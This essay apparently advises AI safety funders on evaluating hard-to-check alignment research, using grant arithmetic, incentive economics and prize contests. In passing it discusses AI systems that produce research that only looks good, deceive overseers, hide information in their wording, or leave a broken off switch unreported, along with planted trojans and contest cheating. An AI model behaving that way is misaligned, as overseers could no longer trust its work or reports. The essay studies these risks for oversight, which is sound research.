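- Write philosophical arguments with subtle, deliberate mistakes, find readers who miss them, and see whether AI assistance lets those readers catch them.
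- Keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialities can use the AI to reproduce them.
- Train a forecasting AI only on data from before a certain date, and score its predictions against what happened next.
- Train an AI on easy problems and test it on harder ones that people can still mark, to estimate how it will do on problems they can't.

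The first of these tests whether reviewers can find flaws deliberately planted in philosophical arguments, and a funder could try it on its own reviewers. Suppose they catch the planted flaws in 6 of 20 theoretical proposals on their own, and in 14 of another 20 with an AI's help. The funder would learn that its unaided reviewers miss most flaws of this kind and that the AI is worth paying for. It would still have to check how often the reviewers reported flaws in sound proposals.

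One commenter on the essay objected that normal science also depends on conceptual thinking, and gave an example from biology. The commenter had found two figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb their chemical messengers, about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would only have confirmed both figures. The commenter's explanation was that one team had measured how fast the chemical left the gap between cells and mistaken that for reabsorption.

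Carlsmith replied that once someone suggests this explanation, biologists can probably test it, so the example still counts as normal science on his definition. The commenter objected that a reader can usually check a missing idea that an AI points out, but can't check an AI's report that nothing is missing. The history of saliency maps supports the commenter, because researchers could have run the test with random weights years earlier if someone had thought of it.

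Another commenter objected to the inference from easy problems to hard ones. An AI that has learned to produce research that looks good to people will do well on every problem people can grade, and may go wrong only on harder ones, where nobody can tell. Planting mistakes in the research partly answers this objection, because the experimenter knows where the flaw is however good the argument looks. But experimenters can't plant kinds of mistakes they haven't thought of.

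A third commenter wanted to drop the three categories and talk only about how easy progress is to verify. The commenter argued that a scientist with a better theory can keep collecting evidence until the doubters give in, but that nothing forces doubters to do so in philosophy, so people with bad ideas can rise and hire others who share them. Carlsmith accepted that ease of verification is what ultimately matters, but thought it important to say what makes verification easy, and considered experiments and formal methods among the main reasons.

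### Whether checking is easier than producing

All this would matter less if checking work were generally much easier than producing it. It is in some familiar cases, such as Sudoku, which Wei mentions in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. A solution takes a long time to find but is trivial to confirm. People who work on alignment disagree about how far this extends.

*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, by Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, relies on the claim that evaluating research is easier than producing it. Leike hoped that AIs would produce most alignment research while people concentrated on evaluating it. His best evidence from academia is an experiment in which the machine learning conference NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees. The committees reached the same decision 77% of the time, even though he estimates that four reviewers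 spend about 12 hours in total on a paper that took at least 1,000 hours to produce.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because most papers get rejected. Suppose each committee accepts a quarter of them. Two committees that decided at random would then agree

0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 62.5%

of the time. The real committees covered (77 − 62.5) / (100 − 62.5) = 39% of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. On the same assumption, each committee would have rejected nearly half the papers that the other accepted. This is still a fair amount of signal for about a hundredth of the effort, as Leike stresses. But agreement isn't accuracy, since both committees could share the same bad taste. Reviewers of an experimental paper also have results to look at, so their agreement says little about how they would do on a theory of future systems.

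Leike concedes much of this. He gives counterexamples, such as a signature, which its owner can write more easily than a stranger can authenticate. He also notes that shops sell a lot of poor nutritional supplements because buyers would need a laboratory to test them. He writes that the best available measure of progress in conceptual alignment work is whether other researchers think there has been any, and that they largely disagree. He replies to pessimists that if nobody can evaluate alignment research, humans are in trouble too, because someone who solved the problem could not convince anybody else. This argument gives a good reason to hope that evaluation is possible but no evidence that it is.

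In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a response to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, Christiano makes the broader claim that in research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". In software security, for example, a researcher may spend months finding a hole in a website, but the owner can confirm it in minutes by watching her break in. Christiano also agrees with Yudkowsky that some of the highest-level questions about alignment will depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning, because companies can build useful products without solving alignment.

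John Wentworth denied in 2022 that checking is easier in general, and his counterexample also comes from computing. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop. For example, it is very hard to check whether a program will stop if it searches for a contradiction in the rules of arithmetic and stops only when it finds one.

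Someone who can't tell whether a program stops can reject it and ask for one that comes with a short proof. A funder can similarly turn down a theory that its author can't explain. This works when any program that stops will do, because the author can choose one that is easy to check. It doesn't help if every system powerful enough to be useful is also hard to check.

As Wei points out, a team of engineers may need years to write the code for a site like Instagram, but people can quickly check whether it works. They can't quickly check that it has no security holes, because that depends on everything an attacker might try. In the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth argued that a single property of this kind is enough to prevent people from outsourcing alignment, if their survival depends on it. A critic replied that Christiano claimed only that checking is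 easier than producing, not that it is easy. Both can be right. If a task takes a century to do and ten years to check, checking it is easier than doing it but still takes too long for any funder.

Yudkowsky doubts that people can judge this kind of work well. In remarks that Carlsmith quotes, he says that effective altruists, whose movement funds much AI safety work, have spent ten years arguing about whether to believe him or Christiano. He says that people can't tell who is right even though both men are honest, so they will do no better when AIs that may be lying offer them ideas about alignment. He has also imagined an essay contest in which a funder asks what it is getting wrong about AI risk. The judges keep giving the prize to someone who reassures them that the risk is even smaller than they thought, so an AI trained on their verdicts would learn to be reassuring.

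The ten-year argument is evidence that conceptual work is hard to judge. If well-informed people split evenly on a yes-or-no question, half of them are wrong, so on average they do no better than a coin toss. But long-running arguments are a biased sample, because people stop arguing about questions they have settled. A fairer test would take older alignment ideas on which evidence has since arrived, and compare that evidence with what readers thought of the ideas at the time. Somebody could do this now, since Carlsmith notes that researchers can now test some hypotheses about deceptive AI that were once purely theoretical.

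A specific objection to a theory is often much easier to check than the theory itself, so it can make sense for funders to pay critics to look for one. Funders learn something definite if a critic shows that an assumption is false of every current model, but they learn much less if the critic finds nothing, just as they do when a model passes a safety test.

### When proofs become cheap

In 2026, AI systems began to produce long mathematical proofs in languages such as Lean, in which a program checks every step against fixed rules of logic. Nobody has to read such a proof to know that it is valid, but someone still has to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses, and decide whether the theorem means what its author says it means. Some funders have made large grants for mathematical alignment work, so they need people who can make this judgment.

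A valid proof can rely on a definition that leaves out something important. Suppose a grantee wants an agent that accepts being shut down. She designs its rewards so that if someone switches it off, it gets exactly what it expected to earn by continuing. If it expected 10 points, it gets 10 for shutting down, and if resisting loses it 1 point, it gets only 9 for resisting. She proves that an agent that maximises its reward will never resist, and Lean verifies the proof. But the agent also won't give up a point to repair a broken off switch, or even to tell anyone that it is broken, because shutting down earns it no more than continuing. Most people would want an agent that "accepts shutdown" to do at least that much, but her definition doesn't require it, and Lean doesn't check whether the definition is adequate.

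The theorem also assumes that the agent maximises this particular reward. Finding out whether trained models do anything similar requires experiments like those on o3, not a longer proof.

Failures are also hard to interpret. MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for corrigibility, its name for an AI's willingness to accept correction. Christiano thinks this is only weak evidence that corrigibility is unworkable, because MIRI would probably also fail at most of the problems that established fields routinely solve.

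When AI can produce proofs quickly, reviewers also lose a rough signal of which questions researchers think matter. A capable mathematician who spent six months on a proof at least showed that she thought the question was worth the time. If an AI can prove 50 theorems about idealised agents in a week, reviewers can no longer tell much from the theorems' number and difficulty about whether anyone thinks they matter.

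Theoretical computer scientists already face the problem that AI has made papers easier to produce, but refereeing them still takes a lot of work. In *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, Feige (2026) reported in August that work done almost entirely by AI and good enough for the field's major conferences was becoming more common. In *On AI Disclosures*, a post in a series that starts from the same problem, Kretschmer (2026) wants journals and conferences to require detailed accounts of how authors used AI.

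The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of those major conferences, has changed its rules for 2027. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. Its committee adopted five rules as experiments:

- Nobody may be an author on more than five submissions.
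- Authors give their names, so that they have to stand behind their work.
- Every submission is public.
- Each paper needs a video in which an author explains it.
- Authors and reviewers may all use AI, and the committee expects them to disclose how.

The two previous STOC conferences received about 800 submissions each. For 2027, the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600, and perhaps many more without new rules. The public list has 1,665 submissions, about 17 for each of the committee's 99 members. If every paper needed three readers and the committee had no outside help, each member would have to read about 50 papers.

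Few of STOC's new rules are about whether proofs are correct. The conference still requires proofs that readers can fully verify, but it also asks authors to explain in the first twelve pages why the result is important, in terms people outside the subfield can follow. It will give substantial weight to clarity, and may reject a paper without full review if the writing obscures the main ideas. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for 20 to 30 minutes on why the problem matters, how the proof works and where the difficulties were, and require an author to appear on screen. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject even a technically strong paper solely because the talk is poor. This is hard to reconcile with the committee's statement that it is still evaluating the paper and not the video.

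Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to evaluate a work such as a string theory textbook: reading it, and looking at who wrote it and how. STOC's reviewers are adding the second kind of evaluation because the first has become too much work. But an author's understanding is only a proxy for a paper's importance, because someone can fully understand an irrelevant theorem, and an AI may find an important one that none of the listed authors can explain.

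STOC reviewers share a list of famous open problems, so a paper that solves one is important almost by definition. Alignment funders have no such list, and Leike's remark about conceptual work suggests that researchers would struggle to agree on one. A funder could still request a video, as STOC does, and also ask the author which assumption of the theorem is least likely to be true of a real model and what would be left of the result without it.

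## How much weight the ability to check should get in dividing a budget

A funder choosing between interpretability and theory has to weigh results that people can test against results that nobody can test yet but that might matter more. She has to guess how much more they matter, but she can use arithmetic to work out how to combine that guess with what she knows about the tests.

### A worked example

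Suppose a funder gives small first grants to 100 projects in one area. Ten of them are good, meaning they would produce something valuable if scaled up, and she can afford to scale up ten. She tests all 100 and picks ten at random from those that pass.

In area A, 90% of the 10 good projects pass the test, and so do 5% of the 90 bad ones. That makes 9 good passes and, on average, 4.5 bad ones, so two thirds of the projects that pass are good. If a good project is worth 1 unit and a bad one is worth nothing, scaling up ten projects that pass yields about 6.7 units.

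In area B a good project is worth 3 units, but the test is no better than tossing a coin. Five good projects pass along with 45 bad ones, so a tenth of the passes are good, the same share as before she tested. Scaling up ten of the passes yields 3 units. Each good project in B would have to be worth 6.7 units for the two areas to yield the same amount.

Now suppose somebody improves B's test, so that 70% of good projects and 20% of bad ones pass. B then does better than A.

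| | Good passes | Bad passes | Share of passes that are good | Value of a good project | Yield from ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area A | 9 | 4.5 | 67% | 1 | 6.7 |
| Area B, coin toss | 5 | 45 | 10% | 3 | 3.0 |
| Area B, better test | 7 | 18 | 28% | 3 | 8.4 |

The last column is a product:

yield = projects scaled up × value of a good project × share of passes that are good

So checkability multiplies the value of the work and doesn't replace it. If area A's good projects were worth nothing, a perfect test would only help her choose ten worthless projects. Interpretability's tests mostly show whether a finding is correct, not how much it is worth. Nanda, for example, thinks he learned little from the months his team spent making autoencoders more accurate. The "1 unit" for area A therefore has to be an average that includes correct results that teach us little.

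The share of projects that are good also limits how much testing can add. If one project in ten is good, a funder who picks ten at random gets one good project on average, while a perfect test would get her ten, so testing can raise the yield at most tenfold. If half the projects are good, testing can at most double it. Checking therefore matters most where good work is rare, as Yudkowsky believes it is in alignment.

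Someone who thinks B's good projects are worth more than ten times as much as A's should therefore choose B even with the coin toss. Some people think this, and they may be right. But the value of a good project is usually the hardest number in the calculation to check, and any applicant can claim a higher one. A theorist who says her success would be worth 1,000 units wins every such comparison without evidence. The funder can at least get estimates from people who aren't asking for the money, and check whether the decision changes within the range of those estimates.

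In the example so far, a bad project wastes only its own grant. On Yudkowsky's stronger view, bad work also obscures good work. Suppose each bad project that she scales up does a third of a unit of damage. A falls to 5.6 units, B with the better test falls to 6.0, and B with the coin toss falls to zero, because the damage from nine bad projects cancels the value of the one good one. Someone who holds the stronger view has a reason to spend nothing on B until the test improves.

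### Paying for a better test

The better test adds 5.4 units to B. She could give up six of her ten large grants to pay for it and still do better than the coin toss, since 4 × 0.28 × 3 = 3.4. She could give up two and still match area A, since 8 × 0.28 × 3 = 6.7. She and other funders can also use the test again next year. If such a test is feasible, funding it can be better than funding more work in either area.

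In area A, halving the share of bad projects that pass, from 5% to 2.5%, would raise the yield from 6.7 to 8.0. Passing every good project instead of 90% of them would raise it only to 6.9. Rejecting bad projects helps more because there are nine of them for every good one. Controls such as rerunning an analysis on networks with random weights help reject bad projects, because they mostly catch findings that would otherwise pass by mistake.

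A second opinion can also help a lot. If two reviewers each pass 70% of B's good projects and 20% of the bad ones, and their errors are independent, then both will pass 4.9 good projects and 3.6 bad ones. Scaling up only those yields 14.7 units for less money. In practice, reviewers with similar tastes will make the same mistakes, so the gain will be smaller.

More applications alone don't help the funder. If she tested 1,000 projects in area A instead of 100, and one in ten were still good, two thirds of the projects that passed would still be good and her ten large grants would still yield 6.7 units. This is one reason Carlsmith worries that difficulty in evaluating alignment research could delay its automation. AIs can produce many more candidate theories, but the funder benefits only if she also gets better at choosing among them.

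The funder would find it hard to learn that a test of theoretical work passes 70% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. She could estimate the 20% by planting flaws in theoretical work and seeing how often the test misses them. The 70% is harder to estimate because she would need some theoretical work that everyone already knows to be good.

### Paying for what is easy to measure

The example treats projects as fixed, but researchers respond to what funders reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. Their main illustration is a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of whatever was on the test. (In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina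 was caught giving her classes the answers.)

In the economists' sharpest result, a customer wants her builder to finish on time, which she can measure, and to pay attention to detail, which she can't. He is happy to do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how he divides his time. The job is worthless to her if he ignores the details. If she offers even a small bonus for punctuality, he puts all his time into finishing early and none into the details. Her best contract is therefore a fixed fee with no bonus, even though she values punctuality and can measure it.

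That result relies on strong assumptions, but the article also gives a more general formula. When the measure is free of error, it comes to:

best bonus = *v*₁ − *d* × *v*₂

Here *v*₁ is what another hour on the measured task is worth to the employer, *v*₂ is what another hour on the unmeasured task is worth, and *d* is the number of hours of unmeasured work that each extra measured hour displaces. If the values are 1 and 3, as in the example of the two areas, the bonus should fall to zero once an hour of measured work displaces 20 minutes of the other kind. If it displaces more, the employer would ideally discourage the measured work. (If the measure is noisy and the worker dislikes risk, the best bonus moves closer to zero.)

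An interpretability team whose next grant depends on verified findings is in a similar position. It can study whether a model has hidden goals and perhaps have nothing to report, or describe another small circuit and pass every test. Most researchers care about more than their next grant, so few would drop the larger question altogether. But the incentive always favors smaller questions, and it gets stronger as funders get better at checking small claims.

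*d* can also change sign. If careful experiments make researchers better at thinking about untestable questions, measured work adds to unmeasured work instead of displacing it, and a funder should reward measured work more than its own value would justify. Much of the argument about whether interpretability distracts people from harder problems depends on *d*, which nobody seems to have estimated for alignment researchers.

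Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another, even if the two have identical abilities. The employer can then offer the first worker strong incentives without harming the other tasks. For a funder, this would mean judging circuit work strictly on its results, while paying some theorists a steady salary that doesn't depend on how much they publish. Putting both under one renewal rule would be a mistake, because whoever wrote the rule would probably base it on what they could count.

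### When only the seller knows the quality

Paying theorists a steady salary also attracts bad theorists. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows how severe this kind of problem can be. Suppose used cars are worth anything from $0 to $2,000 to their owners, with every value equally likely, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Owners know what their cars are worth, but buyers can't tell the cars apart.

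At a price of $2,000, every owner will sell. The average car is then worth $1,000 to its owner and $1,500 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $2,000. If the price drops to $1,500, everyone with a car worth more than that keeps it. The average car still for sale is worth $750 to its owner and $1,125 to a buyer, which is again less than the price. In general, at a price *p* the average car for sale is worth *p*/2 to its owner and therefore

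1.5 × *p*/2 = 0.75*p*

to a buyer. No price works, and no cars change hands, although every one of them would be worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

Able theorists usually have other options, such as a university post or a job at an AI company. If a funder can't recognise them, she will offer everyone the same modest grant, and the best may leave. If five of the ten good projects in area B went elsewhere and bad ones took their places, only 5% of the projects that passed the coin toss would be good, and the yield would fall from 3 units to 1.5.

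But Akerlof notes that the trouble disappears if buyers and sellers have the same information, even if neither knows much about a particular car. A researcher who has spent three years on a theory of idealised agents may have no better idea than her funder whether it will ever be useful. If so, she has no special reason to leave when her theory is good, and the funder gets average work instead of the worst. Researchers may also stay for less money because they care about the problem. So the model applies best to things that researchers know and funders don't, such as how many analyses a team ran before one of them worked.

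Buyers who can't judge quality in advance have some protections. Sellers offer guarantees, which shift the risk from the buyer to the seller. Restaurant chains build brands, and a customer who gets a bad meal can avoid the whole chain. Governments license doctors and lawyers. Funders already rely on reputations and degrees in much the same way, but a brand gives its owner a reason to maintain quality only if customers eventually find out what they bought. If nobody ever learns whether a theory was right, its author's reputation will depend on how impressive it sounded.

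Akerlof also points out that someone who can tell good products from bad ones, and can vouch for them, can earn up to the whole difference between what buyers would pay and what sellers would accept. In alignment, that person is a good grant investigator. People complain that AI safety has too few of them. If area B resembles this market, that complaint is more serious than it sounds, because an investigator there would give good researchers a reason to apply as well as save the funder from some bad grants.

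### Searching where the light is

John Wentworth argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that most of his fellow alignment researchers work on easy problems instead of problems that could plausibly decide whether humanity survives. He compared them to the drunk man in an old joke who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because "this is where the light is".

His main explanation doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. Alice, a new researcher, spends a few months on how to get an AI to report what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors people would use to check. She comes to see why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance work. Bob spends the same months on debate between AIs. He gets some toy results, feels he is making progress, and stays. His funders renew his grant because they can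 see the results, though they can't easily tell whether those results bear on human survival.

This effect can be strong. Suppose 50 researchers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and 20% of the first group and 80% of the second stay on after each round of grants. After three rounds, about 26 people are still working on easy problems and probably nobody is still working on hard ones, even though no one decided that the easy problems mattered more.

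Wentworth thinks individual researchers also turn away from hard problems on their own. Carol, another of his invented researchers, wonders for a few seconds whether she could solve Alice's problem without trusting the sensors. She sees no way to start, so she goes back to something easier. Afterwards she justifies the choice, perhaps by saying that partial progress is still useful or that future AIs can do the rest. He adds that a company in a hurry to build powerful AI will tend to adopt whichever expert's view of the risks best lets it keep hurrying.

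He doesn't try to prove in the post that the popular problems are the wrong ones, and refers readers to other essays for that. He says his selection story could be true even if the easy problems were the right ones to work on. But the story still shows that a funder can't take the popularity of testable research as evidence of its importance, because the research would be popular whether or not it was important.

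Some experimental evidence supports a related effect. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) models several people searching over two rounds among projects whose values are unknown and can be low, medium or high. Before the second round, everyone sees the value of each project tried in the first. Any number of people can choose the same project and each collect its full value.

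Suppose there are five projects and at least five people, and each project has a 60% chance of being worth 0, a 20% chance of being worth 5 and a 20% chance of being worth 10. (These numbers are invented to illustrate their method.) With no information, people spread out across all five projects and get an average of 3 each in the first round. About 67% of the time, they find a project worth 10. In the second round they all switch to the best project, which is worth 8.0 on average, so each person gets about 11 in total.

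Now somebody reveals at the start that one project is worth 5. A person who tries an unknown project instead gets 3 on average in the first round, which is 2 less. She also has a 20% chance of finding a 10 and gaining an extra 5 in the second round, but that chance is worth only 1 on average. So everyone chooses the known project twice and gets 10. The information is true, but it leaves each of them slightly worse off and reduces their chance of finding the best project from 67% to zero. Each person would benefit if the others explored but prefers not to explore herself.

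When the researchers ran a similar game with real players, revealing a medium-value project cut the chance of finding the best one by 56% and the group's earnings by 5%. Revealing a low-value project had no significant effect, and revealing a high-value one helped. They then looked at research on the genetics of 3,864 diseases. If scientists had found a moderately promising gene for a disease before 2000, they were 16 percentage points less likely to make a major breakthrough afterwards than if the early genes had all been disappointing. Finding a moderately promising gene delayed a breakthrough by an average of 2.8 years. To check that this wasn't just a difference between diseases, the researchers relied on scientists' tendency to study a gene earlier if mice have it too, which has little to do with how important the gene is for a given disease.

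Sparse autoencoders, which looked promising until simpler methods beat them, may have been a find of this sort. A funder can counteract this by paying people to try methods nobody else is trying, because she, unlike a single researcher, gains from what the whole group learns.

But the study supports funding untestable theory less than its title suggests. In the game, anyone who tries a project finds out what it is worth, which is the whole reason for wanting people to explore. In area B with the coin toss, someone can explore for three years without anyone learning whether she found something. The study therefore supports variety within testable research more directly than it supports funding research that can't be tested.

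### Replies to the objection

Critics of Wentworth's post have answered that much of what he calls streetlighting is sensible attention to what people can solve, which goes wrong only if they ignore relevance. Simplifying a problem and solving part of it first, which he lists among Carol's excuses, are standard techniques in mathematics and engineering. One critic pointed out that theorists disagree about what the hard parts of alignment are. Most of their lists must therefore be partly wrong, so someone who sticks to a hard problem may be working on one that doesn't matter.

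The same critic thought that such persistence had wasted about as much effort as streetlighting. He guessed that decision theory once took up around 30% of alignment researchers' time, though he asked readers to correct him. He also believed that MIRI had concentrated on decision theory partly because it could hire for it better than for the other problems it considered necessary, which would mean that streetlighting affects theoretical work too.

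The figures for area B assume that ten of its 100 projects are good. If only one is, the coin toss yields 0.3 units, and even the better test yields only about 1. Untestable work may produce nothing, and the funder would have no way to notice.

Others defend testable work on the grounds that researchers who learn to run clean experiments on circuits may later apply the habit to harder questions, and that early results attract people to the field. Both effects are plausible, but the skills also carry over to well-paid engineering jobs at AI companies, and some people suspect that this is part of what attracts recruits to interpretability. A funder could check by tracking everyone who got a first interpretability grant in a given year and counting how many, five years later, had moved to harder safety problems, stayed in interpretability or gone on to build products.

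The two sides also disagree about the remedy. Wentworth wants to recruit people roughly as able as a physicist with a doctorate, because he has seen such people find ways to approach the hard problems, and to keep them mostly apart from the existing field. Yudkowsky also wanted physicists, but for interpretability. The critic doubted that cleverer people would resist the same incentives, and proposed paying researchers more when their results are hard for outsiders to appreciate. That is reasonable under the economists' formula if measured work displaces unmeasured work, but Akerlof would expect the offer to attract many researchers whose work is hard to appreciate because it is poor.

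One later reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* thought it did more harm than good, and said it was wrong about the technical background of people in a leading training programme. Another found much of it insightful but thought people could do great work by following a well-developed curiosity, without aiming at the central problem.

### What the field's history can show

The field's history appears to show the drift that Wentworth describes, with funders and researchers moving towards work that is easier to check. In 2026 a writer compiled a "genealogy" of AI safety from 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, including new organisations, papers, grants and laws. Foundations and strategy, which covers the theory of idealised agents and broad thinking about humanity's future, fell from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60%.

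This work's share of recorded events fell from 67% to 6% because everything else grew much faster, but its own recorded pace rose. The first period had six such events (67% of nine) in nine years. The last had about five (6% of 82, excluding grants) in two and a half years.

Even the counts are hard to interpret. The compiler warns that they measure only what was collected, and that the database covers recent years in far more detail. It also counts a new institute the same as a paper. Nearly a third of the events in the last period concern governance, many of them summits and laws, and a new law doesn't take a researcher away from theory. The counts also don't show why anything changed. Researchers may have left theory because nobody could check it, or because the arrival of large language models finally gave them something to experiment on.

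One comparison in the same database counts against Wentworth's story. Relative to recorded grants, interpretability produced about 37 times as many papers as the average research direction, while the theory of idealised agents produced fewer than average. If funders were paying mainly for visible output, grants would probably track papers more closely. However, AI companies pay for much of the interpretability research themselves, and their researchers' salaries don't appear as grants. A proper test of Wentworth's story would require the renewal decisions of a few large funders and the results each applicant could show at the time.

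### What other funders will do

The worked example had one funder making ten grants. If she could make 20, she would run out of good options in area A, where only 13 or 14 projects pass. Each of those has a 67% chance of being good, compared with about 1% for the projects that fail. Once she has funded the projects that pass, her next grant is worth about 0.01 units in A and 0.3 in B, even with the coin toss. Returns in real fields diminish more gradually than this, but a larger budget still justifies a larger share for work that is hard to check.

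Other people's money has the same effect. Suppose some of A's passes would find another funder anyway, while nobody else would touch B. A grant in A then adds something only when the project would otherwise have gone without:

0.67 × (1 − share funded anyway) = 0.3

This holds when the share is 55%. If more than 55% would get money without her, she does better in B, even with the coin toss. Effective altruists call an area neglected when few others are paying for it. Areas where progress is easy to check tend not to stay neglected, because other funders can see the same test results.

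Testable safety work no longer seems to depend on funders who focus on alignment. Another group used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, and it labelled 2,328 as AI safety. Interpretability was the largest topic, with 657 papers, while the theory of idealised agents had 27, though its researchers often publish elsewhere. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a visible link to a safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 that the group could read in full did, or 16%. That share is a lower limit because the search could miss links, and it covers all safety topics together.

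Neglect alone is a poor reason to fund an area, since other funders may have looked at it and found nothing good. The 55% figure applies only if the good projects in B exist and are worth three times as much.

### Benefits to AI capabilities

Safety research can also make AI systems more capable, and a funder who thinks AI is already advancing too fast should count that against it. In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, argues at length that this has happened. His main example is training models on human feedback, which safety researchers developed partly in the hope of supervising more powerful systems later. When OpenAI applied it to language models, people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT used the same kind of training, and its launch brought many billions of dollars into AI.

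Christiano, who worked on the technique, thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect without it. He has also argued that some progress now makes later progress slower and less abrupt, because it uses up the easy improvements. Ngo replies that people applied this argument to whichever part of AI they wanted to speed up. He says the researchers got the opposite of what they said they wanted, though he doesn't claim to know that the acceleration was bad for the world.

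Training on human feedback is an awkward example for anyone who favours checkable work, because it was about as checkable as alignment research gets. A funder could see that it worked by asking people which answers they preferred, and so could a company with a product to sell. In the worked example, if each good project in A also did 0.55 units of harm by speeding up AI, A's yield would fall from 6.7 to 3, the same as B's with the coin toss.

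It isn't clear that interpretability deserves a deduction for its effect on capabilities. Some researchers say that nobody has yet used it to make a major advance that wouldn't have happened otherwise. Others think it has shaped how engineers understand neural networks in ways that are hard to trace. If the tools get better at explaining why a model fails, developers will presumably use them to fix ordinary failures as well as dangerous ones. Companies will then have a commercial reason to pay for the work, so less would be lost if a funder stepped back.

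## Choosing between grants and prizes, and where the money has gone

A funder who has chosen an area still has to decide whether to pay before or after the research. If she gives a grant, she has to judge a plan and the people behind it. A prize pays for finished results, so she needs a way to judge them, and the researchers need other income in the meantime. Staged funding, as in the budget example with 100 first grants, starts small and adds more money if the work passes a test, so it works only if the test is reliable.

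Prizes shift the financial risk from the funder to the entrants, which makes them look cheap. Suppose a team needs $150,000 to spend six months on a problem and has a one-in-ten chance of winning. Entering makes financial sense only if the prize is at least $1.5 million, and the team still has to find the $150,000 up front. Smaller prizes mostly attract people who already have a salary or would have done the work anyway.

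### Two contests at ARC

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has run two prize contests with very different judging. The 2022 contest was about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to report truthfully what it has learned. In ARC's example, a camera watches a diamond, and a thief steals the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the picture still shows it. A model may have inferred that the diamond is missing, but training could teach it to report that the diamond is safe, because a person looking at the picture would think so.

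Nobody could test a full solution, so the Alignment Research Center (ARC) judged proposals by whether it could find a counterexample. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered at least $5,000 for a training strategy that handled every counterexample ARC had already described. A strategy ARC had not considered could win $50,000 if it looked promising enough or if finding a counterexample took a new idea.

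One group of entrants proposed rewarding the model when a second AI could use its answers. ARC objected that the model could hide information in its choice of words while still giving false answers. Proposals with this flaw got an honourable mention. ARC had to make a further pessimistic assumption about the world to break the proposals that fixed it, and those won prizes.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. That averages about $1,400 per proposal, too little to support anyone for long. ARC admitted to making "many fuzzy judgment calls" and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It had already considered most of the approaches submitted, and nobody won the top prize.

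The rule was a clever way to judge theory because ARC could apply it without knowing what a solution would look like. But winning only showed that a proposal overcame ARC's existing objections, and ARC published new ones alongside the results. ARC had also wanted to teach people about the problem, and familiar ideas were acceptable for that purpose.

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) chose a challenge problem with a numerical answer. Entrants write a program that reads the weights of a small random network and estimates the network's average activations over all possible inputs, using less computation than running the network on a huge sample of them. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* explains that a highly intelligent system may not be fooled by test scenarios, so ARC wants methods that work from the weights. Random networks are a first step towards trained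 ones.

AIcrowd, the company that hosts the contest, scores each entry by a formula in which lower is better:

score = squared error × max(0.5, compute used / compute allowed)

Suppose two programs each have a squared error of 0.002. If one uses its whole compute allowance, it scores 0.002. If the other uses 40%, it scores 0.001. Using only 10% would also give 0.001, so entrants can't win with an inaccurate program that uses very little compute. The final ranking comes from a fresh run on networks that no entrant has seen.

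Automatic scoring still needs people to check for cheating. ARC warned at the start that entrants could cheat the program that counts how much computation they use. The organisers tightened the rules between the two main phases. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), code allowed in the first phase could get a team disqualified in the second.

Code can also score well without teaching anyone anything. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore set aside $30,000 of a pool of more than $150,000 for the entries that most improve its understanding, to be awarded at its own discretion. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) say that the judges will probably start with the written explanations of the highest-scoring entries, so the score reduces how much they have to read. A funder could copy this for circuits by running the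 automatic controls first and then asking experts which of the surviving findings matter.

### Other ways of paying

The interpretability contest with the clearest results so far was also one of the cheapest. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* (2023) offered $8,000 in total. For one of its challenges, the organisers planted four secret trojans in an image classifier, each of which made it misclassify pictures containing a certain ordinary feature. Entrants could use any method to identify the four features. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, two entries found all four trojans, two found three and one found one. The organisers had the answers, so nobody had to judge how convincing an explanation sounded. The reward was $1,000 per trojan, split among those who found it, so the five successful teams received at most $800 each on average.

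Martian has offered $1 million for interpretability work, focusing on models that write code. People can run a program and inspect each step, which makes it easier to say what a model should be computing. Martian wants methods that beat simple baselines and carry over to other programming languages. It also asks for regression tests, which check that a fix has not broken anything that used to work. But it plans to award grants and prizes by how much progress a paper could make on four broad problems: whether methods generalise, are useful, are complete and can scale. Two careful judges could disagree about how much progress a paper could make, so this is closer to a grant competition than to ARC's leaderboard.

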